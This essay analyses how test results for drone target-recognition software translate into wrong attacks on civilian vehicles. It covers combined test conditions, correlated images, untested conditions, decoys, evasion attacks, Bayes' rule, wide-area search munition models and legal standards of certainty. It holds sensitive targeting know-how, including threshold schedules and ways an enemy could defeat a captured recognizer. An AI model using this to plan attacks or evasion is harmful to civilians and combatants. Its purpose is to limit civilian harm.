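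Higdon examined what happens when testers never combine conditions. An Air Force evaluator he consulted said that testers commonly started from a baseline, changed one thing, recorded images, and changed it back before varying anything else. They seldom if ever tested complex combinations. To measure the harm, Higdon simulated tests of two competing recognizers on one target, varying the turret position, camouflage, and a revetment (a man-made barrier that hides part of the vehicle). Each condition had 40 simulated images, one for every nine degrees around the target. Higdon set the true detection rates himself, so he could check every estimate against them.

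| Detection rate in Higdon's simulation | Recognizer 1 | Recognizer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98% | 85% |
| Turret turned | 88% | 85% |
| Camouflage | 80% | 75% |
| Revetment | 78% | 70% |
| All three, predicted by adding the separate losses | 50% | 60% |
| All three, from simulated images | 13% | 33% |
| All three, true rate | 19% | 28% |

If the first recognizer's separate losses of 10, 18 and 20 points simply added up, it would still recognize half the tanks under all three conditions. It actually recognized fewer than one in five. Adding up losses also ranked the recognizers wrongly in some cases. For a target with a turned turret and camouflage, this method put the second recognizer ahead by 75% to 70%, but on the simulated images the first was ahead by 73% to 48%.

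Higdon's remedy was to choose the conditions better. Three factors that are each present or absent give eight combinations. He tested the baseline and the three combinations with two factors present, which took no more images than the usual practice, and fitted a logistic regression. Its intervals contained the true detection rate in all eight combinations, including the four he had not tested. For seven factors at five levels each, a full test would need over 78,000 conditions. He sketched a plan that would need 63, by first finding which factors matter and then concentrating on those.

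These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Higdon generated his data from a logistic formula, so his regression had the correct form by construction, but a real recognizer may not follow that formula. Across 32 further simulated data sets, switching to logistic regression reduced the share of true rates falling outside the intervals from about three in eight to about one in eight. Testing all the combinations roughly halved the average error of the estimates, but testing only a well-chosen half did not clearly reduce it. Higdon also simulated only detection rates, so the thesis contains no direct evidence about false declarations.

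Regression is still better than leaving cells blank or guessing. A permission that relies on it should list which cells testers measured and which a formula filled in. A few dozen extra trials in the most dangerous filled-in cells would at least reveal a collapse like the one in Higdon's table.

### Four hundred pictures of twenty vehicles

Every interval so far assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that an error on one picture does not make an error on the next more likely. Tests often break this assumption because taking another picture of the same vehicle costs less than obtaining another vehicle. Suppose a test report lists 400 pictures of civilian vehicles, but the testers had only 20 vehicles and photographed each one 20 times. If one of them is a truck with a long pipe on its roof that looks like a gun barrel, the recognizer may get most of the 20 pictures of that truck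 wrong.

Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation. At 0, the result for one picture of a vehicle gives no clue to the results for the others. At 1, the recognizer gets all the pictures of a vehicle right or all of them wrong. With a within-vehicle correlation of 0.3, the information in the test shrinks as follows:

> 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7
>
> 400 pictures ÷ 6.7 ≈ 60 independent pictures

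If the recognizer made no errors, an analyst who counted 400 independent trials would report an upper limit of 0.7% on the error rate. An analyst who counted 60 would report 4.9%. Taking more pictures of the same vehicles barely helps, because even thousands of each would be worth no more than about 67 independent trials. Spreading the 400 pictures over 200 vehicles, two of each, would make them worth about 308.

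The correlation depends on the sensor and the test plan. Two frames of thermal video taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. Radar images differ more. Dudgeon notes that changing the radar's angle by a few degrees significantly alters the pattern of bright and dark speckles. The vehicle still has the same shape and cargo, though. Higdon, who reported that evaluators counted images of a target from different angles as repetitions of the same condition, recommended repeating each angle as well. Images can also be correlated because they were taken in the same day's weather or at the same test site. A test of a hundred vehicles that all drove past on one cloudless morning has a sample size of one for weather.

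A report can deal with this by listing the number of different vehicles, sites and days next to the number of pictures, and showing which vehicles caused the errors. If it gives only the number of pictures, the reader should assume its intervals are too narrow.

The records of what each object really was can also be wrong. Higdon warned that such mistakes bias the results and that checking the records takes a lot of tedious inspection by hand. Low error rates are especially sensitive to these mistakes. The invented recognizer made two false declarations in cell A, so if one of those "trucks" was really a tank entered in the wrong row, half of the measured error rate came from a clerical error.

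### Conditions that no tester tried

A confidence interval allows for chance in which vehicles were tested, but not for conditions that differ from those in the test. The invented test took place without snow, so its report has no cell for snow. With no trials in snow, the exact method gives an interval from 0% to 100% for the error rate there. Staff officers who use cell C on a snowy day because the range and clutter match are assuming that snow makes no difference. Reports of Maven's poor results in snow suggest that it can make a large difference.

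Higdon made the general point that leaving a condition out of a test amounts to assuming that it does not affect the final decision. Dudgeon cautioned that running a recognizer over large data sets may give no insight into how it will perform in situations the data leave out. If a test contains no burning vehicles, increasing it from 1,000 pictures to 100,000 will narrow every interval but give no information about how the recognizer performs on burning vehicles.

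A test can miss rare conditions even if it samples the real world fairly. Suppose that thick smoke surrounds one civilian vehicle in 200, and that the recognizer declares 60% of civilian vehicles in smoke to be tanks. A random sample of 400 civilian vehicles has a 13% chance of including none in smoke. If it includes two, they have little effect on the average, since vehicles in smoke contribute only 0.3 percentage points to the overall false declaration rate. But smoke is most common during shelling and fires, when people are fleeing in whatever vehicles they have, and the recognizer would declare 60% of those caught in the smoke to be tanks.

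Dividing the work between contractors and government makes gaps in testing more likely. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), in the journal of a test engineers' association, notes that developers have their training data, but the Pentagon may have no right to see it. Government testers may then be unable to tell which conditions are new to a recognizer. They might spend a week testing it on desert roads that appear thousands of times in its training data, and only an afternoon on wet forest that is missing from the data. The article adds that contractors and developmental testers do much of their work in controlled settings, which may not capture the complications of real operations.

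A software update can itself create an untested condition. According to the same article, a model's behaviour changes when developers update the training data, and random steps in training make results hard to reproduce. A new version could therefore match the old one in all four invented cells but behave differently in fog. Testers would need to repeat at least the most dangerous cells before applying the test figures to a later version.

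### Copies that fail together

Having a second drone confirm a target gives less protection against mistaken attacks if both drones tend to make the same errors. In cell B, the recognizer declares 2% of civilian vehicles to be tanks. If two drones made their errors independently, both would be wrong about the same civilian vehicle 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 vehicles. But if both carry the same software and see the vehicle from a similar angle, an error by the first will probably be repeated by the second. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both are wrong 0.63% of the time, about 16 times the rate for independent errors. If they always err together, the rate stays at 2% and the second drone adds no protection.

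Systems from different companies can also fail in the same way. If both were trained on the same images, and those images don't include a local make of tractor, both may misidentify it. A view from another side or with another type of sensor gives a better check, and so may a person, whose mistakes tend to have other causes. Testers can measure how much protection a second system adds by showing both systems the same vehicles and counting how often they make the same error, which can't be worked out from error rates measured in separate tests.

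Shared failures also make errors cluster in time. One human gunner may mistake a certain tractor for a tank while the next recognizes it, but 200 drones with copies of the same recognizer all share its weaknesses. The average false declaration rate may be low because that tractor is rare in the country as a whole. But in the one district where farmers use it, every drone will tend to make the same mistake on the same day, until somebody notices and changes the order or the software.

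### Camouflage, decoys and other deception

An enemy who knows about recognizers will try to create conditions in which they fail. Camouflage, such as the radar-scattering nets Dudgeon mentions, lowers the detection rate. In Higdon's simulation, camouflage alone lowered it by 18 percentage points for the first recognizer, but that figure reflects the rates he built into the simulation, not a trial with real nets.

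Missed tanks can put civilians at risk indirectly. When detections fall, a force may lower the recognizer's threshold so that it declares objects with weaker scores to be tanks. The recognizer will then find some of the camouflaged tanks, but it will also mistake more trucks and buses for tanks than the staff would expect from the test report.

Decoys work the other way. A good inflatable tank exists to produce a declaration, so a recognizer that makes few errors on trucks may declare 80% of decoys to be tanks. Suppose that the enemy places 20 of them in the invented valley among 980 civilian vehicles:

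> (980 × 5.85%) + (20 × 80%) = 57 + 16 = 73 false declarations among 1,000 non-targets

Decoys raise the false declaration rate from 5.85% to 7.3%, although the recognizer is no worse at telling trucks from tanks. How much harm these extra errors do depends on where the decoys stand. An attack on a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon, while an attack on one beside a farmhouse may kill the family inside. A test report should therefore list decoys separately from civilian vehicles, and the staff need to know whether the testers used any. Even if they did, the enemy can later build a new kind that the test did not cover.

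Other deception targets the software itself. The same 2024 article describes evasion attacks, which alter the input so that the software fails to detect an object. The altered object may look normal to a person. An enemy who captures a drone can test paint patterns on its recognizer until one works. The computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia shows that capture is a realistic prospect.

An error rate predicts performance only against a mix of vehicles like the one in the test. An enemy using deception changes that mix by looking for the worst case and repeating it. If one paint pattern in a hundred hides a tank completely, a test on a fair sample of patterns would show a loss of about 1% of detections. But an enemy who finds that pattern may paint it on every tank, and the system would then miss them all.

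Testers can also search for failures. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* mentions DeepTest, a tool that changes the brightness, contrast, scale or rotation of images to produce difficult test cases. Such a search is a good way to discover that a recognizer mistakes buses for tanks at dusk, but it doesn't measure how often that will happen in an operation, because the test cases were chosen to be difficult. A permission should list the conditions under which the recognizer failed as conditions to avoid. Adding these cases to the trials used to measure an error rate would make both the rate and the search results harder to interpret.

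### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Since testers cannot try everything, developers can add software that estimates how closely each new image resembles the training data and flags poor matches. One method flags images to which the recognizer gives a low confidence score. Another measures how far the features the recognizer extracts from a new image are from those of the training images. A third runs several recognizers and flags objects on which they disagree.

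All of these ways of flagging unfamiliar images can fail, and for reasons that also make recognizers fail. The Air Force's experimental recognizer remained confident while it was mostly wrong, so a flag that depended on low confidence would mostly have stayed off. Several recognizers trained on the same images may agree on the same wrong answer. Measuring an image's distance from the training data works best when the change is obvious, such as a different sensor. An unfamiliar armoured bank van may share so many features with a tank that it falls close to the tanks in the training data, and a flag would matter most for that type of vehicle. Software that rates how typical an image is can also rate a plain image from an unfamiliar source, such as a snowfield with one dark shape, as more typical than the cluttered images it trained on.

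A flag has two error rates, just as a recognizer does. It misses some unfamiliar objects and raises false alarms on familiar ones. Suppose that the invented drone carries such software and observes 1,000 civilian vehicles in a day, 40 of them in a sudden snowfall. The recognizer declares half of the vehicles in snow to be tanks. The added software flags 80% of the objects in snow and 5% of those in familiar conditions:

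| Invented example | Vehicles | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In snow | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| In familiar conditions | 960 | 48 | 912 |

Without the flags, the recognizer would make 20 false declarations in the snow. The software fails to flag eight vehicles. If its misses are unrelated to the recognizer's errors, about four of those eight will be false declarations, a large improvement. If it misses the vehicles that look most like tanks to the recognizer, all eight could be. The 80% figure is consistent with both cases, so testers would have to report how many false declarations remain after flagging, which is the number that matters for an attack.

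Of the 80 flags that day, 48 are false alarms about vehicles in ordinary conditions, so an operator who checks the flags will find most of them pointless. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the false alarms but leave more vehicles in snow unflagged.

The 80% figure also covers only the unfamiliar conditions that testers thought to try. Software that flags 80% of vehicles in snow may flag only 20% in smoke. Testers can estimate roughly how much the rate varies by asking the developer to leave several conditions out of the training data, one at a time, and measuring the share of objects the software flags in each omitted condition. If the results vary widely, that is a reason to rely on the lowest figure rather than the average, although the rate could be even lower in conditions that were not tested.

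## From errors per object to wrong attacks per mission

The test measured how often the invented recognizer declares a civilian vehicle to be a tank. The staff now have to work out the chance that a declared tank is a civilian vehicle, and estimate how many civilian vehicles the drone will attack by mistake during a mission.

### The chance that a declaration is right

Suppose the invented drone observes 100 tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles in the conditions of cell A, at short range over open ground. With a detection rate of 90% and a false declaration rate of 0.5%, the recognizer should declare 90 of the tanks and 25 of the civilian vehicles. Of these 115 declarations, 90 (78%) are correct. The recognizer errs on only one civilian vehicle in 200, but civilian vehicles outnumber tanks 50 to 1, so more than a fifth of all declarations are wrong.

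The same count works for any mix. The number of right declarations is the number of tanks times the detection rate, and the number of wrong ones is the number of civilian vehicles times the false declaration rate. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that a declaration is right:

> right ÷ wrong = (tanks ÷ civilian vehicles) × (detection rate ÷ false declaration rate)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The mix of vehicles comes from the operation, and the ratio of the two rates comes from the test. In cell A that ratio is 90 ÷ 0.5 = 180, so a declaration multiplies the odds of a tank by 180. With one tank to 50 civilian vehicles, the odds after a declaration are 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, which is 3.6 ÷ 4.6 = 78%. In cell D, at long range in clutter, the ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. With the same mix of vehicles, the odds are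 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12, so 11% of declarations are right.

| Chance that a declaration is right (invented data) | 1 tank to 1 civilian vehicle | 1 to 10 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short range, open ground | 99.4% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| B: short range, clutter | 98% | 80% | 44% | 7% |
| C: long range, open ground | 98% | 81% | 46% | 8% |
| D: long range, clutter | 86% | 38% | 11% | 1% |

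A supplier who tested with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles could truthfully advertise that 99.4% of declarations in cell A were right, but on a road with 500 civilian vehicles for every tank, about three in four declarations from the same recognizer would be wrong. The table also assumes that the measured error rates are exact. With one tank for every 50 civilian vehicles, the intervals for the false declaration rates allow the share of correct declarations to be anywhere from 50% to 97% in cell A and from 4% to 36% in cell D.

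Test reports often present results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false declaration rate as the threshold changes. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, objected that these curves give only the chance of a declaration given an object's true identity. Kerns built a spreadsheet for comparing recognizers that adds a second type of curve, which gives the chance of each true identity given the declaration. The spreadsheet also lets users enter their own base rates. The second curve is closer to what a commander needs, provided that a base rate is available.

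When a recognizer reports its confidence as a probability, that number also depends on a base rate, which the developer has to assume. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists this assumption among the operating conditions. Suppose the software reports a 90% probability that an object is a tank, assuming tanks and civilian vehicles are equally common. The odds are then nine to one. If there are actually 50 civilian vehicles per tank, the odds drop to nine to 50, a probability of about 15%. An operator who sees "90%" can't tell which mix the developer assumed.

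The base rate also varies between places within one operation. In the invented valley, the staff expect a tenth of civilian vehicles to be in the conditions of cell A and half in D. Suppose that four in five tanks are in D, the rest are in A, and civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by 50 to one overall. Then 88% of declarations in A and 16% of those in D are right. The false declaration rate in B and C is only 2%, but every declaration there is wrong because there are no tanks. An order that allowed attacks wherever that rate was 2% or less would permit attacks in both cells.

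### How many wrong attacks to expect

A high chance that each declaration is right does not mean few wrong attacks. If the invented drone observes four tanks and 200 civilian vehicles in cell A, the force should expect 3.6 right declarations and one wrong one. If the drone observes 200 tanks and the same 200 civilian vehicles, the force should expect 180 right declarations and still one wrong one. The chance that a declaration is right rises from 78% to 99.4%, but the people in the civilian vehicles are in just as much danger.

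The expected number of wrong declarations is the number of civilian vehicles times the false declaration rate, here 200 × 0.5% = 1. If a declaration is enough for an attack, that is also the expected number of wrong attacks. Chance may produce none, or three. If errors on different vehicles are independent, the chance of at least one is

> 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

The same 200 vehicles in cell D would lead to 20 wrong attacks on average. Given the interval for that cell's error rate, the average could be from 4 to 53.

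These sums depend on whether repeat sightings of a vehicle count separately. Suppose the 200 observations are really 20 local vehicles that each pass ten times. If the recognizer gives the same answer about a vehicle at every pass, the chance that it declares at least one of them a target is only 9.5%. If its answers at different passes are independent, the chance is 63% again, and each driver runs a 5% risk over the ten passes. Similarly, a drone that circles a truck for a closer look may give its recognizer more chances to err. The staff therefore need to know whether the testers counted errors per vehicle, per pass or per image.

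They must also count the same kinds of object that the testers showed. Applying the rate for trucks and buses to every car in the valley would probably overstate the danger, since few cars look like tanks. If they left out farm machinery because no tester had tried it, they would understate the danger.

### Models of search munitions

In the early 2000s, researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out this arithmetic for wide-area search munitions. These are expendable aircraft that fly over an area, look for targets and dive into the first object that their software declares. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, used the term "false target" for anything that might fool the recognizer, such as an object of similar size and shape. The central formulas are:

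> α = η × f
>
> chance of no false attack while searching area A = e^(−αA)

Here η is the average number of false targets per square kilometre, and f is the chance that the munition attacks a false target it encounters. If the munition attacks everything it declares a target, f is the false declaration rate. The product of η and f is α, the false target attack rate, which is the average number of false attacks the munition would make per square kilometre if it could attack more than once. A is the area searched in square kilometres, and e is about 2.718.

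Suppose the 200 civilian vehicles are spread over 50 square kilometres, so that η is 4. In cell A, α is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02, and αA is 1. The chance of no false attack is e⁻¹, or 37%, which matches the earlier result of a 63% chance of at least one. Jacques calculated that, with a single target in 50 square kilometres, the chance of mission success starts to drop rapidly once α exceeds 0.01. The invented recognizer's α is twice that even in its best cell.

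A munition with one warhead can destroy either the target or a false target, depending on which it declares first. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, give the chances for one target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. With d for the detection rate:

> chance of attacking the target = d × (1 − e^(−αA)) ÷ (αA)
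>
> chance of attacking nothing = (1 − d) × e^(−αA)

The remaining probability is the chance of attacking a false target. For one tank among the 200 civilian vehicles in cell A, the munition has a 57% chance of attacking the tank, a 39% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle and a 4% chance of attacking nothing. In cell D it has a 3% chance of attacking the tank and a 97% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

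Kish and colleagues also examined the declaration threshold, and linked the two rates that it controls with a simple ROC curve:

> f = d ÷ (c − (c − 1) × d)

The number c measures how well the recognizer separates targets from false targets. It is the odds of a declaration for a real target divided by the odds for a false target. At c = 1 the recognizer is guessing. For the invented recognizer, c is about 1,800 in cell A and 13.5 in cell D.

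In their example, c is 100 and the munition searches for one target among an average of 25 false ones. The munition has its best chance of attacking the target, 54%, at a threshold where the detection rate is 72% and the chance of attacking a false target is 32%. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 20%, the best detection rate is 56%, and the chance of attacking the target falls to 48%. If the threshold is so low that the munition declares every object it sees a target, the detection rate is 100%, but the same formulas give only a 4% chance of reaching the target before attacking something else.

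Kish and colleagues then let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the best schedule lowers the threshold throughout the search and ends by declaring every object a target, a tactic they call "go for broke". This is optimal in the model because a munition gets no credit for finishing its search without attacking, and there is no penalty for civilian deaths unless the planner sets a cap. In their example, changing the threshold improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed threshold. An order that relies on a test report should therefore require the tested threshold for the whole flight.

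The formulas rest on strong assumptions. The researchers treat false targets as stationary and scattered at random, independently of each other, with a known average density. They also assume that the munition covers the ground once and that errors at different objects are independent. Real vehicles move and gather in markets, car parks and refugee columns. Suppose that 100 civilian vehicles cross part of the invented valley on nine days out of ten, and 1,100 on market day. The average is 200 vehicles a day, which gives an average of one wrong declaration in cell A. On market day the average rises to 5.5, so an order based on the overall average would be most dangerous when the most people are on the road.

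Jacques showed that the mix of objects is one reason copies of a recognizer fail together. In one example, 60% of false targets have a 5% chance of drawing an attack, 10% have a 10% chance, and 30% have a 20% chance, for an average of 10%. But if one munition has already declared an object a target, that object is probably of a type that is easy to mistake for one, and the chance that a second munition also declares it a target is 14.5%.

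Some evidence supports the mathematics. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, reports that a detailed Air Force simulation closely reproduced the theoretical results. A related experiment used a remote-controlled car with a camera to look for coloured shapes of different sizes. A planner cannot learn from either one how many trucks are in a real valley or how they are spread out.

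### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

Expected harm is the error rate multiplied by exposure, so an error rate above zero cannot limit harm unless exposure is also limited. Suppose an order lets the hypothetical drone attack declared tanks in cell A until further notice, on a road that carries 200 civilian vehicles a day. The force should expect one wrong attack a day, or 30 a month. A recognizer with a tenth of the false declaration rate, 0.05%, would reduce the expected number to three a month, but the total would still reach 30 if the order stayed in force for 300 days.

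When a drone searches new ground, the area it covers grows with its flight time. Kish and colleagues calculate this area by multiplying the width of the strip the sensor covers by the drone's speed and flight time. At 100 km/h, a drone whose sensor covers a strip 500 metres wide searches 50 square kilometres in an hour. A drone that circles above a road covers no new ground, but new vehicles keep arriving, so it needs a time limit even if the order already restricts it to a small area.

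The formula also gives the largest area that can be searched at a chosen level of risk. With four civilian vehicles per square kilometre, keeping the chance of any false attack below 10% limits the search to about 5.3 square kilometres in cell A and 0.26 square kilometres in cell D.

Searching a smaller area can make a munition more likely to attack its target. Kish and colleagues consider a target that has an 86% chance of being within 1 km of its reported position. The munition spirals outward from that point to a radius of 5 km, and with five false targets per square kilometre, the search area contains almost 400 of them. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 20% and uses one threshold throughout, the best threshold is so strict that the munition has only a 5.7% chance of attacking the target. Putting a radius of 1 km and a detection rate of 70% into the same formulas gives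 a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 19% chance of a false attack. The smaller radius helps because most of the false targets are more than 1 km from the reported position, while the real target probably isn't.

A limit on the number of attacks has to cover the whole force. A single-warhead munition can make at most one wrong attack, but a unit may use many munitions. If it divides the 50 square kilometres among ten of them in the conditions of cell D, each searches 5 square kilometres containing 20 civilian vehicles. Each munition has an 86% chance of making a wrong attack where there is no tank, so the unit should expect almost nine wrong attacks in total. Kish (2005) points out in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* that an unarmed aircraft that passes declarations to other units is mathematically equivalent to one with unlimited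 warheads, because it never has to stop searching.

Limiting attacks also doesn't make any of them more likely to be right. With one tank to 50 civilian vehicles in cell D, a limit of five attacks would still mean four or five wrong ones on average. In cell A it would mean about one. (An order could instead cap the number of wrong attacks, but then someone has to recognize them in time.)

Sometimes no threshold setting meets the commander's wishes. Kish describes a hypothetical commander who wants a better than 50% chance of attacking a strategic target and a less than 30% chance of attacking anything false. The analysts divide a map into zones with different densities of false targets, calculate the best threshold schedule for each number of warheads, and find that none meets both goals. If the commander had only given a yes-or-no order to attack, the conflict would have stayed hidden, and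 whoever set the threshold would have decided how to resolve it.

### Where base rates come from in war

Kish and colleagues write that planners can get all the relevant quantities from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (its units and equipment). That may be reasonable for the number of tanks, but an order of battle does not list false targets such as farmers' trucks. Jacques was more careful, noting that the density of false targets depends on both the terrain and the target. A search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will produce far fewer false attacks than a search for a command van around a highway junction.

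Staff officers can count civilian traffic in earlier drone footage, as they did for the invented valley, or use satellite images and pre-war road surveys. Each source has weaknesses. A pre-war survey doesn't reflect who has fled or arrived since, and last week's footage may predate a curfew, a fuel shortage or a ceasefire. Analysts also make mistakes when counting vehicles in footage, and will undercount tanks under netting.

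Another method is to fly the drone without permission to attack and work backwards from its declarations. The share of objects that it declares depends on the base rate and the two error rates, so:

> share of tanks = (share declared − false declaration rate) ÷ (detection rate − false declaration rate)

If the invented recognizer declares 25 of 1,000 vehicles in cell A to be tanks, the estimated share of tanks is (2.5 − 0.5) ÷ (90 − 0.5) = 2.2%, or about 22 tanks. Across the interval for the false declaration rate, the estimate runs from 8 to 27, which is rough but usable. If the recognizer declares 120 of 1,000 vehicles in cell D, the estimate is 40 tanks, but the range is 0 to about 170. The method therefore fails in the cell where the staff most need it, and people would have to check a sample of the declarations there by other means.

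Attacks can make even a correct base rate out of date. Suppose there are 10 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles in cell A, so that 78% of declarations are right. Once the force has destroyed eight of the tanks, two remain, and only 42% of further declarations are right. Surviving crews may also hide, which further lowers tanks' share of the vehicles in view. The recognizer's error rates have not changed, so the staff could not tell from the test report that most declarations are now wrong.

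Forces seldom publish the counts needed to tell how far off such estimates are, but the models can be used to calculate the effect of a bad one. In the example with 25 false targets and a 20% cap on false attacks, if the planner sets the threshold for 25 but the area contains 50, the chance of a false attack rises to 35%. If the area contains 100, the chance is 56%.

Rosario therefore advises planners to overestimate the number of false targets. The munition will then fail to attack some targets it could have attacked, but the chance of a false attack will stay below the cap. This works only if the guess is too high, and it deals with just one of the numbers in Bayes' rule. To avoid overstating the chance that a declaration is right, the staff should use a high estimate of the number of civilian vehicles and a low estimate of the number of tanks.

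Rosario also suggests dividing the recognizer's score c by the expected number of false targets and requiring a result of at least, for example, 4. This would allow the invented recognizer to search among about 450 civilian vehicles in cell A, but only three in cell D. The ratio is useful for matching the size of a search to the quality of a recognizer, but 4 is a weak safety standard, because the ratio is exactly 4 in the example with 25 false targets, where the munition tuned for the best chance of success has a 32% chance of attacking the wrong object.

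## Deciding how much certainty an attack requires

At short range over open ground (cell A), with 50 civilian vehicles for every tank, the staff estimate a 78% chance that a vehicle the invented recognizer declares a tank really is one. Somebody still has to decide whether 78% is high enough to fire, and more testing won't settle that.

### Weighing a wrong attack against a missed tank

Decision theory offers a rule for choices like this. Count the loss from leaving a real tank alone as 1, and the loss from attacking a civilian vehicle as L. If a declaration is right with probability p, attacking costs (1 − p) × L on average, and holding fire costs p. Attacking has the lower expected loss when

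> p > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (L + 1)

If L is 20, a wrong attack counts 20 times as heavily as a missed tank, so p has to exceed 20 ÷ 21, or 95.2%. The force therefore needs more than 20 right declarations for each wrong one, but it gets only 3.6 in cell A, where there are 50 civilian vehicles per tank.

L is how many escaping tanks a commander should accept to spare the people in one truck. No amount of testing the recognizer can determine that number, because it is a choice of policy and ethics. The choice belongs to whoever is responsible for the attack.

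Once somebody has chosen L, the staff can turn it into a limit on traffic. A declaration in cell A multiplies the odds of a tank by 180, so dividing 180 by L gives the number of civilian vehicles per tank below which the rule allows an attack. The other cells work the same way:

| Weight of a wrong attack (L) | Required probability | Cell A limit (invented data) | Cell B limit | Cell C limit | Cell D limit |
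|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 180 | 40 | 42.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 36 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 9 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

With L at 20, ten civilian vehicles per tank are too many to permit an attack in cell A. A declaration then has a 94.7% chance of being right, which a briefer might round to 95% and present as a pass. In cell D, at long range in clutter, the valley would need to contain more than three tanks for every civilian vehicle to permit an attack.

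The staff can also work backwards from an existing order to find what it implies. If the order lets the drone attack any declared tank in cell D, where there are 50 civilian vehicles per tank, the force will make about eight wrong attacks for each right one. The order makes sense only if missing one tank is worse than attacking eight civilian vehicles. Some commanders might sign such an order even though few would endorse that judgment in writing.

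Uncertainty in the measured rates complicates the choice. At the top of its interval, cell A's false declaration rate is 1.8% instead of the measured 0.5%, and the limit for L = 20 drops from nine civilian vehicles per tank to 2.5. Keeping the measured rate and raising L from 20 to 72 would have the same effect. A staff that raises L as a precaution and also uses the top of the interval has allowed for the same concern twice. The commander may want that, but the staff should write down which precaution covers which risk, because otherwise the next person to revise the order may remove both.

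L also changes with the situation. If a tank left alone today has a 75% chance of being destroyed before it does any harm, the expected harm from holding fire falls to a quarter, so L rises from 20 to 80 and the required probability rises to 98.8%. If the tank is about to fire on a column of friendly troops, holding fire might be four times as harmful as usual, which lowers L to 5 and the required probability to 83.3%.

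L should also depend on how many people are likely to be in the civilian vehicles that the recognizer mistakes for tanks. A value chosen for a truck and its driver is too low if most of those vehicles are buses, so whoever sets L should check which civilian vehicles caused the errors in the test.

Even with a well-chosen L, the force needs limits on area, time and number of attacks, because the rule doesn't cap total harm. The rule also includes only two options, attacking or holding fire, but an order could let the drone refer doubtful cases to a person.

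### The legal standards in their own words

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a house or school is being used to contribute to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". The drafters didn't specify how much doubt triggers either rule.

Governments and experts have filled the gap differently. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares their wording:

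| Source | Certainty or doubt, as Sari reports it |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol | Attackers must seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt" |
| British manual | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| Norwegian manual | A lawful target must be "more likely than not" |
| French and Spanish manuals, NATO doctrine | "Reasonable certainty" |
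| US manual | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than "mere speculation" |
| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | Whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back |

Many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. American policy has sometimes come close to it, though. President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes on terrorism suspects outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. This policy was stricter than most lawyers think the law of war requires. Sari treats positive identification standards in general as policy tools for applying the law, not as evidence of a legal threshold.

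Since its July 2023 revision, the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The previous edition denied that customary law contained any such presumption. Sari still cites the 2023 edition in 2026. The presumption gives commanders a starting point, but "indicates" is no more precise than "reasonable certainty".

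Courts usually judge the attacker's belief after the attack. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. This standard protects a commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake. With a recognizer, the information available includes the test report. A commander who had read that the recognizer declared one in ten civilian vehicles to be tanks in cell D would find it hard to argue that a declaration there was enough by itself to support a reasonable belief.

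Of these standards, only Norway's converts directly into a number. "More likely than not" means above 50%, which is the loss rule with L at 1. On a fair reading of the Norwegian manual, this threshold applies alongside the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, so a commander at 51% who could get a closer look would have to take it. On its own, the threshold would allow attacks in cell A with up to 180 civilian vehicles per tank, and at that ratio almost half the attacks would be mistaken.

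"Reasonable certainty" leaves far more room for interpretation. Two officers could truthfully say they had applied the rules of engagement even if one took the phrase to mean 80% and the other 99%. In cell A, the first would let the drone attack with up to 45 civilian vehicles per tank, and the second only with fewer than two.

Some experimental evidence suggests that experts diverge this much on a related question. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman and colleagues gave military officers and academic experts invented combat scenarios and found little agreement on how much civilian harm a military gain could justify. That question concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack can fail that test even when the target is certainly a tank, for instance if the tank is parked against a hospital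 wall.

The study therefore can't show how experts would interpret "reasonable certainty" about a target's identity. It is more relevant to L, since choosing L also means weighing civilian lives against a military gain. Experts who disagree about how to weigh these in proportionality cases will probably disagree about L too.

### Whether to put a number on it

Some legal scholars want a more definite standard. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer, proposed in 2012 that the law should include a "quantum of information" that a commander must have before attacking. Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, addressed the same problem in *Killing in the Fog of War*, published the same year. Sari cites both, along with later work by Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, for the idea that the required certainty should depend on the military advantage of an attack and the danger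 of a mistake.

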